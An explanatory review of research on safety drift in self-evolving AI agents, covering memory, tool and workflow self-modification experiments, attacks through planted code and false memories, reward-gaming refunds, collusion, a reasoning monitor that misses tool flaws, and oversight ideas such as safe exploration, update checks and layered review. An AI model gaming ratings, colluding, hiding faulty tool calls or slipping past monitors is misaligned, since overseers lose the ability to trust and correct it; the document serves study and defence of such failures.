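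The results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence that isolation caused the decline. The starting score of 3.6 means the attack already worked well before the agents had evolved. Wang and colleagues also report no comparison group that evolved in the same way but received outside feedback about safety, so the decline could have come from repeated training or accumulating memory rather than isolation.

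Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They describe agents that joined an invented lobster religion called "Crustafarianism", added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, and proposed a compact symbolic language that people would struggle to read. These selected conversations can't show how common such behaviour was, or whether the underlying models became less safe over time.

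It is also doubtful that Moltbook was isolated. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) agrees with Wang and colleagues that no human users took part in the interactions. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people wrote the configuration files that determined what the agents believed and how they responded.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for more direct human involvement. OpenClaw agents normally wake up on a regular schedule, so Li treated irregular posting times as a sign that a person had prompted the agent. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, with the rest in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Posting times are an indirect measure, and they were not significantly linked to signs of human involvement in the posts'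 content. Li also cites a 404 Media investigation, which found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Moltbook is therefore a poor test of a theorem about isolated agents.

### Systems that receive outside feedback

Most agents in use receive corrections from users and updates from developers, so they are not isolated. If any of this feedback contains information about human safety standards, the isolation condition fails and the theorem no longer applies. The system could still be unsafe, because the feedback may be too rare or wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how much feedback would be enough.

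Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies. Rules or human reviewers could filter the agents' output before the agents learn from it. Developers could compare the agents with an earlier safe version at intervals and restore it if they had drifted too far. They could also mix in outside data. Wang and colleagues also suggest making the agents' output more random and having them forget periodically, but neither adds new information about safety. By their own argument, such measures might slow a decline but could not restore what the agents had lost.

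The result may matter more for agents that receive feedback, but none about safety standards, which are the only information the isolation condition concerns. Suppose a coding agent learns every day from running tests on real software, but the tests provide no information about whether its code could hurt anyone. Under the inequality, that agent is as isolated as one with no outside contact, so its knowledge of human safety standards can only stay the same or shrink.

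## What happens to safety when agents change themselves?

Coding agents now exist that learn every day from software tests but never from anything about human safety. Several research groups have let roughly similar agents modify themselves and measured how safely they behaved before and after. In most of the experiments, the agents became less safe, often without anyone trying to corrupt them.

These agents were self-evolving, but most of the studies provide no evidence that they were also open-ended, and the usual definitions of self-evolving agents don't require them to be. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) requires that an agent change itself in response to some measure of success, keep the changes from one session to the next, and decide for itself when and what to change. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*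 (Jiang, 2026) adds that the agent must repeatedly learn from experience it generated under its current policy. An agent could meet all these conditions without doing anything an observer would find new.

We can still learn something about open-ended agents from these results. Suppose an agent starts helping people write malware because it has stored a lot of advice about getting coding tasks done. An open-ended agent that stores advice in the same way could fail in the same way, since producing novelty wouldn't protect it. A reassuring result would be weaker evidence about open-ended agents, because researchers test agents on fixed lists of known dangers, and an open-ended agent might produce a danger that isn't on any list. None of this applies to something like the program that proves theorems about knots, because it has no safeguards to lose.

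### Drift and attacks

Endogenous drift is a loss of safety caused by an agent's ordinary self-modification, with no attacker involved. In an attack, someone plants something harmful for the agent to pick up, such as a false memory or a tool containing malicious code. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on an open-source agent called Hermes through the process it uses to modify itself, and all 40 persisted. That should worry anyone who runs Hermes, but we can't infer from it how Hermes would behave without attackers.

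A filter for malicious input may stop an attack, but it would not stop drift if each thing the agent learned was harmless on its own.

We have to look at how the agent changed to tell which of the two has happened, because the safety test afterwards often consists of harmful requests in either case. An agent that learned only from harmless work and then agrees to write malware has drifted, even though the tester is playing a malicious user.

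### Training on its own data

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports the broadest set of tests. It uses the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. The tests covered the model, memory, tools and workflow separately.

An agent can change its model through Absolute Zero, a method in which a single language model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues used standard sets of harmful requests to compare Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they had started from. Every model gave fewer safe responses after self-training. The team also repeated the training on two of the smaller models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps. Safety tended to decline gradually as training went on.

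Something similar happened with SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and practises on tasks based on its own recent failures. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the websites.

Some of the Absolute Zero models began as base models, which have learned to predict text but had little or no training in refusing harmful requests. Developers would not normally release a base model as an assistant, so the decline in safety in these models is weak evidence about products. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through instruction training also became less safe after it practised planning tasks generated by another method, AgentGen.

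It is harder to tell how much of the decline came from the models choosing their own training material. *SEABench* cites earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened a model's safeguards. To separate the effect of that choice from the effect of further training, researchers would have to train a second copy of each model for just as long on human-written problems.

### Remembering what worked

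An agent can also become less safe while its model stays the same. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent called SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent) that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model. The agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the same set of real software problems that the Darwin Gödel Machine used, and summarised strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put those strategies into its prompt and asked it to write harmful code.

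With the strategies, the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In about a quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced anything that counted as a successful attack. The drop in refusals therefore somewhat overstates the practical harm, although a more capable agent might have succeeded in more of those cases.

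Experiments in web-based and simulated physical environments, reported in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggest why advice about fixing software can make an agent more willing to write malware. Experience from harmless tasks is nearly all about carrying tasks out, so it strengthens an agent's tendency to act instead of refusing. When the agents also met harmful tasks and stored experience of refusing them, safety declined less, but they began to refuse harmless requests too.

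This explanation fits SE-Agent, but the comparison does not rule out others. The first test used no memory and the second added text about coding to the prompt, so perhaps any long text about coding would have had the same effect. A better control would give the unchanged agent a coding manual of the same length.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested agents that copy whatever earned good feedback before. They wrote short histories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models through the memory system of AgentNet, an agent framework. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models gave unsafe responses in 71.8 per cent of cases, compared with none when the same models had no memory.

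The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 71.8 per cent reflects how readily agents follow a misleading record, not how often they would build up such a record themselves.

They therefore also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and let the agent collect its own memories. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Each safety check used only ten queries, so a single query could move the result by ten percentage points. Even so, a developer who stopped testing the agent after 50 rounds would have seen nothing wrong.

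Chen and colleagues report a related pattern from PASB, a benchmark that tests whether agents go along too readily with what users tell them. Twelve models decided what to keep in lasting memory. They failed later tests 71.9 per cent of the time when they had stored something, compared with 45.0 per cent when they had not. However, the researchers did not randomly assign agents to store or not store claims, so the stored claims may simply have been more persuasive.

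### Writing tools and borrowing them

Shao and colleagues ran two experiments on tools, one on drift and one on attacks. The two are easy to confuse because both produced high failure rates.

In the experiment on drift, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive file, and could save the program it wrote as a reusable tool. It then got a similar task in which a carelessly written tool could do damage. The second archive, for instance, might contain a file whose name would make the computer write it outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. The rate ranged from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. In about half of these failures, the tool was flawed. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

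There were only 25 cases per model, so each case accounts for four percentage points. More importantly, we don't know how often the same agents would have written unsafe code if they had started the second task from scratch. Language models often write insecure programs anyway. When an agent saves a tool, one mistake can affect every later task that uses it, but this experiment doesn't measure how much of the 65.5 per cent comes from that.

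In the experiment on attacks, the researchers inserted malicious code into real software projects from GitHub to make 371 samples, then asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The best of six models refused 27 samples (7.28 per cent), and GPT-4o refused only one. This is strong evidence that agents should not install whatever they find on the internet, but it is not evidence of drift, because the danger came from the planted code and the agents had not yet changed.

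### Picking the best of several answers

The last experiment changed only how an agent organised its work. A program called AFlow searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems, starting with an agent that wrote one answer. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement was to write three answers separately and then combine them or choose one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent, even though nothing about the new arrangement looks dangerous.

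A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that each attempt independently has a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, and that the final step picks an answer that complies whenever there is one. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts are refusals, which has a probability of

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 per cent. That is close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request tend to be alike, especially with the low-randomness setting that the researchers used. Still, the calculation shows how an agent can become less safe although none of its parts has changed.

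The researchers also found that the final step tended to select more detailed answers. In one case, it passed over a harmless simulation for a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server. Selecting the more complete program is usually right for ordinary coding problems.

### How far simple remedies helped

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. They told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and to decide independently. In the final step of the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety.

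| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, SE-Agent | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, SE-Agent | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory, handwritten histories | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

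Every remedy improved safety, but none restored it to its original level. Extra safety training after self-training also helped the model only partly, raising one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

The largest gain came in the experiment with planted code, where prompting agents to assess each project's safety first raised the best model's refusal rate from 7.28 to 69.0 per cent. So the agents could often recognise malicious code but had not been looking for it. A fuller test would also count how many harmless projects they refused.

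### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

To blame self-modification for a failure, we need to know what the same agent would have done without it. The *SEABench* team built their benchmark around this comparison. (Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the team, also co-wrote the position paper by Sheth and colleagues.) Their agent is a personal assistant to a fictional user, with 89 linked files covering email, calendars, health, finances and so on. As in OpenClaw, the agent's own instructions, memory and skills are files that it can rewrite. Each test sequence has four steps:

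1. The agent works through five ordinary tasks and may change either its instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. It gets feedback on whether it completed each task, but never on whether it acted safely.
2. The researchers switch off self-modification and give the agent five new tasks. It can complete all of them safely, but a habit from the earlier tasks might now do harm.
3. A twin that has never modified itself attempts the same five tasks.
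4. A language model judges whether each agent acted safely, and whether any failure traces back to an earlier change.

The 48 sequences cover four areas of a user's life and four kinds of harm: privacy violations, carrying information or permissions into the wrong setting, inventing facts, and skipping confirmation or authorisation. No task contains an attack. In one failure, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

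The agents that had modified themselves completed more of the new tasks, 47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent for their twins. They also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, or 43.9 per cent:

| Model | Safety failures after self-modification | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 of 240 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 of 240 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 72 of 240 | 30.0% |

The twins had no failures in the 720 tests, partly because of how the researchers chose them. They kept only tests that the twin passed at first, then rewrote tasks up to five times in search of cases where the modified agent failed and the twin didn't. Across every version of every task they tried, which is a fairer comparison, the modified agents failed in 32.2 per cent of 3,435 attempts and the twins in 24.3 per cent. That is about a third more failures, a gap far too large to be chance. It is probably still larger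 than the difference in everyday use, because the researchers were searching for tasks that the modified agents would fail.

Across 720 tests, agents that changed their tools failed 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for those that changed their instructions and 37.1 per cent for those that changed their memory. An agent may reconsider a remembered rule each time it reads the rule, whereas a flaw in a tool takes effect whenever the tool runs.

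Tool flaws were also the hardest to catch. The team built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and tested it on Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught roughly 90 per cent of failures from instructions or memory but only 54.8 per cent of those from tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

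### When experience outweighs training

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model keeps its trained habits after experience that favors the opposite behavior. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool for mathematics, gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool, and then tested it on hard ones.

A correct answer earned a reward of 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool reduced the reward by 0.7, and reasoning directly reduced it by 0.2. If the model gets an easy problem right either way, it earns 0.5 with the tool and 1.0 without it. On a hard problem, the tool is worth its extra penalty of 0.5 if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. An ideal agent would therefore stop using the tool on easy problems and keep using it on hard ones if it helped that much.

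Instead, the models also used it less on hard problems. In the table, DPO trains the habit from pairs of better and worse responses, and GRPO trains it by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Tool use at first | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
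| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

After five rounds, the two trained models did slightly worse than the one with no extra training. Losing the tool probably explains only part of this, because the model with no extra training cut its tool use by 20 points but lost less than 5 points of accuracy.

The team's second experiment bears more directly on safety, since neglecting a tool is hardly a safety failure. Eight agents played a game in which each chose whether to collude. Colluders' money grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did, while everyone else kept what they had. Han and colleagues had trained the agents not to collude. When success took four colluders, this training cut collusion from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 per cent with DPO and to 35.7 per cent with GRPO.

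The training then lost its effect if collusion was easy. In one game, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, and some cited the previous round's result as their reason. But when collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. The agents moved towards whatever had worked in earlier rounds, which was sometimes the behaviour that the researchers wanted.

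In a third experiment, agents bargained in two groups, one trying to raise a value and the other to lower it. The model trained with DPO to keep to its role did so consistently over six rounds, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini broke their roles more and more often. The training therefore lasted in one setting but not in others, which supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's general claim that the benefits of alignment "erode rapidly".

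None of the models' weights changed during these experiments. The researchers only added the record of past decisions and rewards to the prompt. Lin and colleagues do not count an agent as self-evolving if it merely stores everything that happens, so these agents might not meet their definition. A developer could presumably undo this kind of change by clearing the record, which is easier than undoing changes to a model's weights.

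### How common is drift without an attacker?

These experiments show that drift can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues, whose survey draws on 683 papers, warn that the work they discuss on experience and selection does not establish "the prevalence of attacker-free drift". Their warning was about other studies, but it also applies to Shao and colleagues, who wrote many of the memories themselves, and to *SEABench*, whose team set out to find failures. Individual reports, such as those Sheth and colleagues cite about OpenClaw agents, can't provide a rate either, because they don't include the number of agents that caused no trouble.

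Some experiments that include attackers provide limited evidence. Chen and colleagues describe SkillMisevo-Bench, in which agents learned reusable skills from a mixture of harmless and malicious tasks and were then tested in new sessions. Attacks in the new sessions succeeded 41.3 per cent of the time if an agent had learned from nine malicious tasks, 35.3 per cent after three, and 16.0 per cent after none. We can't say how much of the 16.0 per cent is due to drift from self-modification without a comparison to agents that had never learned any skills, since they might also have fallen for some of the attacks.

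Self-modification can also make an agent safer in one respect and less safe in another. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) reports that agents using one method of improving their skills looked up information more actively. They did better at their legitimate work, but they also came across more content that attackers controlled. Each encounter was less likely than before to lead to a successful attack, but attacks can still succeed more often overall if encounters increase enough. Suppose an agent used to meet malicious content in 20 per cent of its tasks and fell for half of it, so that attacks succeeded in 10 per cent of tasks. If it now meets such content in 40 per cent of tasks and falls for 30 per cent of it, attacks succeed in 12 per cent.

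Chen and colleagues recommend measuring drift on its own by giving agents a stream of harmless experience, repeating a fixed set of safety tests, and recording which changes the agents select and reject. They add that stable results would also be informative, within the range tested. Such a study would also have to follow many agents. If harmless experience caused serious drift in 1 agent in 100, researchers would need to follow about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

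## Can limits and oversight keep pace with an agent that keeps changing?

A study of 300 agents might show how often harmless experience makes an agent unsafe, but it would not stop that from happening. To prevent it, or at least catch it early, a developer can limit what an agent may try, check each change before the agent keeps it, or have people and other models monitor it as it runs. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards in narrow settings. Sheth and colleagues recommend most of the others only as directions for research.

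### Trying only what is probably safe

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a machine or a medical treatment without trying any that score below a safety threshold. They tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a wrong setting could be painful.

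SafeOpt has to start from at least one setting known to be safe. It assumes that similar settings get similar scores. A statistical model called a Gaussian process combines this assumption with the test results so far. For every untested setting $x$, it gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

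Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version to tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone. Their program could test a setting only if

$$\mu(x)-2\sigma(x)\ \ge\ h$$

The left-hand side is a pessimistic estimate of the score. From the settings that passed, the program selected those that might be the best or might reveal more safe settings, then tested the one whose score was most uncertain. It tuned the drone without any failures.

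Suppose a drone has one tuning dial, and $h$ is 50. Before any tests, the model predicts a score of 50 at every position, with a standard deviation of 10. In the model, scores at positions $d$ clicks apart have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/32}$. Engineers then measure a score of 70 at position 0.

| Dial position | Predicted score | Two standard deviations | Pessimistic score | Pessimistic score after testing position 3 |
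|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.6 | 9.4 | 58.2 | 70.8 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 13.1 | 52.0 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 15.9 | 46.2 | 67.2 |
| 5 | 59.2 | 17.8 | 41.4 | 60.8 |
| 6 | 56.5 | 18.9 | 37.6 | 53.9 |
| 7 | 54.3 | 19.5 | 34.8 | 47.3 |

At first the program can test only up to position 3, although the predicted scores beyond it are all above 50. It tests position 3, which has the most uncertain prediction of the permitted settings, and the drone scores 72. That result reduces the model's uncertainty about nearby positions, so the program can now test up to position 6.

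Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and ends up close to the best setting it could safely reach. Their proof uses a far more cautious margin than two standard deviations. SafeOpt will never find a better setting that lies beyond a wide stretch of unsafe ones.

### When similar actions have different consequences

The proof also requires a limit on how sharply the score can vary, which researchers express as a bound on the function's "norm". *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that too low a bound can easily lead to unsafe tests, while too high a bound can leave the search stuck. In realistic applications, it seems impossible to work out the right bound from prior knowledge. Researchers can't find it by trial and error either, because the search has to be safe from the first test.

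*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety in practice of safe Bayesian optimization methods that depend on an assumed bound. Newer methods estimate the bound from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for one of them. Another, *PACSBO* (2024), still has to assume that the function belongs to a particular smooth family.

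Suppose the drone's motors cut out from position 5 onwards. After the test at position 3, the model would still give position 6 a pessimistic score of 53.9. The program would test position 6 next because its score is the most uncertain of the permitted settings, and the drone would fall.

Similar programs can have very different consequences. Changing a few characters can turn a command that deletes one temporary folder into one that deletes everything. There is also no agreed way to score the safety of an arbitrary program. SafeOpt chooses from a fixed list of options, but an open-ended agent keeps producing artifacts that nobody listed in advance.

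SafeOpt also assumes that testing one option does not change the results of the others. An agent that sends an email or edits a shared file changes the situation it acts in next. Some methods allow for this by requiring that the agent can always recover from any state it reaches. But Sui and colleagues note that these methods are much more complicated, and that a policy that meets this requirement doesn't always exist.

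Sheth and colleagues suggest adapting the idea to open-ended agents by keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. In complex domains, a language model could estimate how novel and how risky a new behaviour is. This may be a useful filter, but the SafeOpt theorem would not apply, because a language model's estimate of risk has no proven margin of error.

### Finding only what people want

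In the benchmark Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery, a MAP-Elites search would have to fill the wanted cells with good solutions without ever producing one for a forbidden cell. Each cell would represent a recognisable kind of thing, and the program could choose only which stored solutions to copy and alter.

The meanings of the cells might help the program avoid forbidden outputs. If pictures of wolves were forbidden, for example, the program might stop making altered copies of its pictures of dogs. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler version, in which novelty search must find as many different robot policies as possible without testing one that crashes into a wall. They present both versions as ideas, without results.

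The task is difficult because MAP-Elites can determine which cell a solution belongs to only by testing it. To avoid forbidden solutions, the search would have to predict the outcome of each test. If 500 of 10,000 candidate robots would crash and a predictor catches 99 per cent of them, five would still crash. A more cautious predictor might catch all 500, but it would also reject many good robots. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ask what must be given up to reach a given level of confidence, as well as whether reaching it is possible.

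Whether a forbidden test matters depends on the kind of harm. A robot that crashes in a simulation damages nothing, so a developer can often run dangerous tests there. Simulation, like a sandbox, helps less when a test produces dangerous information. The benchmark also covers only the forbidden cells that the researchers thought of, and an open-ended search may find a danger that none of those cells represents.

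### Rules that stay fixed

Some limits don't require an estimate of risk. Sheth and colleagues suggest that certain rules should hold no matter what an agent has learned. Such rules can still work when much of what the agent has learned is new, if they concern its actions. For example, a bank's software can block every payment that a person has not approved, however original the agent's reason for paying.

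Many rules, such as "do not mislead customers", are harder to turn into software because someone or something has to interpret them. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could do this by reasoning step by step about whether an action complies. The rule and the program that applies it should be kept where the agent cannot edit them. A reminder in the agent's prompt is weaker, and the reminders Shao and colleagues tried restored only part of the safety their agents had lost.

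Fixed rules also leave gaps. An agent forbidden to email strangers might post the same message on a public website. Sheth and colleagues accept that rules cannot cover every unsafe behaviour, but recommend using them to prevent particular kinds of failure.

### Checking each update

A rule about payments does not stop an agent from storing bad advice. For that, a developer can check each change before the agent keeps it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measured what such a check gains and what it costs. (They are a different team from the one that attacked the Hermes agent.)

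Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, puts agents in a simulated market based partly on real trading records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The agents run on Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi K3. The underlying model never changes, but an agent can rewrite its memories or a document of trading skills. In each of 1,800 task sequences, the agent learns from five trading episodes. The researchers freeze a copy of the agent before the first episode and after each one, and test the copies on episodes that the agent never learns from.

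Some sequences repeat one kind of market, to test whether the agent can apply what it learns to new cases. Others switch to unrelated markets, to test whether it forgets. Others reverse a pattern it has just learned, to test whether it gives up an outdated rule. The score is the agent's return, minus penalties for breaking trading limits or losing too much along the way.

To study checks on updates, Lin and colleagues had agents propose new versions of their skills document. One policy accepted updates freely. The other policy's safeguards required an update to improve results on internal tests and limited how much it could worsen any single result. The researchers then tested every proposal, including the rejected ones, on unseen episodes.

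| Measure | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates: accepted, but lowered the score on unseen episodes | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements: rejected, but would have raised that score | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that raised that score | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between internal tests and unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

"Harmful" here means that the agent traded worse, not that it hurt anyone.

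The safeguards halved the harmful updates mainly by accepting far fewer updates overall, with the share that agents saved falling by 61 percentage points. The internal tests were no better than before at predicting results on unseen episodes. Applying a stricter threshold to the same unreliable test mostly means accepting fewer harmful updates but rejecting more helpful ones, so a developer needs a better test to reduce both errors. Accepted updates were more likely to help under the safeguards, but a strict threshold can have that effect just by rejecting updates that would have made no difference.

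If both percentages count the same decisions, the safeguards prevented 6.2 harmful updates and missed 16.5 improvements per 100 decisions. That exchange is worthwhile if a harmful update is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a missed improvement. It was worthwhile in this market, since agents with safeguards scored higher on unseen episodes and forgot less. For an agent with access to someone's email, a harmful update could do far more damage, but missing an improvement that would have fixed a safety flaw could also be damaging.

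Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a safeguard preserved an outdated rule. After a market pattern reversed, one proposal raised the score by 12.1 on the new task but lowered it by an average of 2.9 on earlier ones. The safeguard required that fewer than a quarter of the tests get worse. The figures imply four tests, so one worse result was enough to reject the proposal. Removing this requirement would not have helped, because the program would have chosen a different proposal, which had the highest average but scored 8.9 lower on the new task. The checker needed information about which old tests still described the market, and the average score could not provide it.

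Having more proposals also made it harder to choose a good one. When agents wrote four proposals per update instead of one, the best proposal improved, but the agents' scores on unfamiliar episodes fell by 1.5. An agent that produces more proposals therefore needs a checker that is more accurate as well as faster.

### Limiting the size of each step

A developer could also limit how much an agent may change at once. Sheth and colleagues call these limits complexity or novelty budgets and suggest that they would help people keep up with what the agent produces.

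A limit on how much an agent may change its own code works only if the changes are measured from the right starting point. An agent allowed to rewrite 5 per cent of its code each day could replace all of it in 20 days by choosing different lines every day. If the developer instead compares each version with the last one people reviewed, the agent has to stop at 5 per cent and wait for the next review.

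The size of a change is also a poor guide to its danger. A limit on how many lines of code an agent could change would probably have allowed the Darwin Gödel Machine agent to stop logging the markers that exposed fake tool calls.

EvoPathBench provides some indirect evidence. One of its methods, SkillOpt, makes only limited edits to the skills document and keeps an edit only if it improves the average score on internal tests. After learning unrelated tasks, agents using SkillOpt did worse on an earlier skill in 20.8 per cent of cases, compared with 23.6 per cent for agents that never updated. But when the SkillOpt agents' scores fell, the average drop was 5.6, compared with 3.1 for the agents that never updated.

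The order of the tasks mattered too. In a separate trial, SkillOpt agents that learned from five episodes in the original order finished 5.6 above agents that never updated, while those that learned from the same episodes in reverse finished 3.9 below. SkillOpt differs from the other methods in more than the size of its edits, so these results do not isolate the effect of a budget, but they do show that a series of small, approved edits can still end in a large loss.

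Lin and colleagues therefore also recommend keeping old versions, so that a developer can restore one if a problem appears later. Restoring an old version can undo changes to a skills document, but not emails the agent has already sent.

### Layers of review

People cannot examine everything a fast agent produces. Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which automatic monitors that use little compute screen every output and pass worrying cases to more capable models or to people.

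Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 20 are dangerous. Its monitor, like the one from *SEABench*, catches 71 per cent of these and wrongly flags about 10 per cent of the safe outputs. Each day it would send reviewers about 14 dangerous outputs and nearly 100 safe ones. At an hour per case, this would take about 14 people working full time, and the monitor would still miss about 6 dangerous outputs a day.

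Better reviewers would not solve this problem, because they can't catch what the monitor doesn't send them. But reviewers could check a random sample of the outputs that the monitor lets through. If they checked 20 a day, they would find a missed danger about once a week. Most of the dangerous outputs that the monitor misses would still get through, but the developer would learn what kinds of danger it misses.

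People could also guide the search by choosing which of its results to develop further. Woolley and Stanley combined human selection with novelty search, which made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing whether human selection can also make the results safer. Human selection is slow and expensive, so they suggest training a model on people's preferences and letting it make most of the choices. People would still have to check the model's choices, as they would with any model trained to make judgments.

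### Overseers that keep learning

If a developer trains a monitor once and never updates it, an open-ended agent's later outputs will be harder for the monitor to predict. Sheth and colleagues suggest building overseers that learn alongside the agent and might even be open-ended themselves. Such an overseer would adapt to new kinds of output and adjust how uncertain it has to be before it raises an alarm. Sheth and colleagues report no tests of this idea.

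The overseer's reliability would depend heavily on what it learned from. If it treated every approved output that drew no complaint as safe, it could learn to approve slow-acting harms. The agent and the overseer might also drift in the same direction, so their rate of agreement would stay high while both moved away from what people want. A developer could check for this by regularly testing the overseer on cases that people had judged and kept hidden from both systems, but those cases would contain only dangers that people already understood.

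A learning overseer is another changing system that people have to supervise. The developer can make this easier by restricting what the overseer may do. An overseer that can only approve an action, block it or ask for help could do less damage than the agent it watches, even if people found its reasoning hard to follow.

### Understanding what the agent has made

Human review works only if reviewers understand what they are reviewing. Hughes and colleagues argue that as artifacts become more complex, people may lose the ability to give informed guidance. The system would then no longer be learnable for them, and so no longer open-ended. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system has to help its human observers keep understanding it to be useful as well as safe.

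The claim about usefulness is too strong for some products. People can use FunSearch's packing rule without understanding it, because they can check whether it works by counting the boxes. Understanding matters more when no simple test measures what people care about, as with a proposed change to a country's tax system. Some safeguards, such as a limit on payments, also restrain an agent that nobody understands. But people need to understand the agent reasonably well before they can judge whether it is safe to relax the limit.

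One way to gain that understanding is to analyse how the agent works internally. Hughes and colleagues expect this to take a great deal of effort in each new domain, though AI systems might eventually do much of it. Ecoffet and colleagues add that a search may invent new kinds of neural network, and existing tools might not work on them. They compare the problem to reverse-engineering the human brain, which neuroscientists have still not managed to do.

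The other approach is to prefer systems that explain their products or are designed to teach people. These explanations can be false or useless, so a developer should test them. Two groups of reviewers could predict what the agent will do in new cases, with only one group reading its explanations first. If that group's predictions are no better, the explanations aren't helping reviewers understand the agent's behaviour. The developer could repeat this test every month and pause the agent if the predictions got steadily worse.

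Even reviewers who understand an agent may not be able to steer it. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a field as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems that nobody needs. They want such systems to bring unexpected and potentially important artifacts to people's attention, because reviewers can't give feedback on something they never notice. They consider directing a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended an unsolved problem.

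## What evidence should a developer have before release?

Nobody yet knows how to steer an open-ended agent reliably, so before releasing one, a developer needs evidence of how it behaves with its safeguards in place. Developers usually test a finished model, but a self-evolving agent keeps changing after release, so the version people use a month later may be untested.

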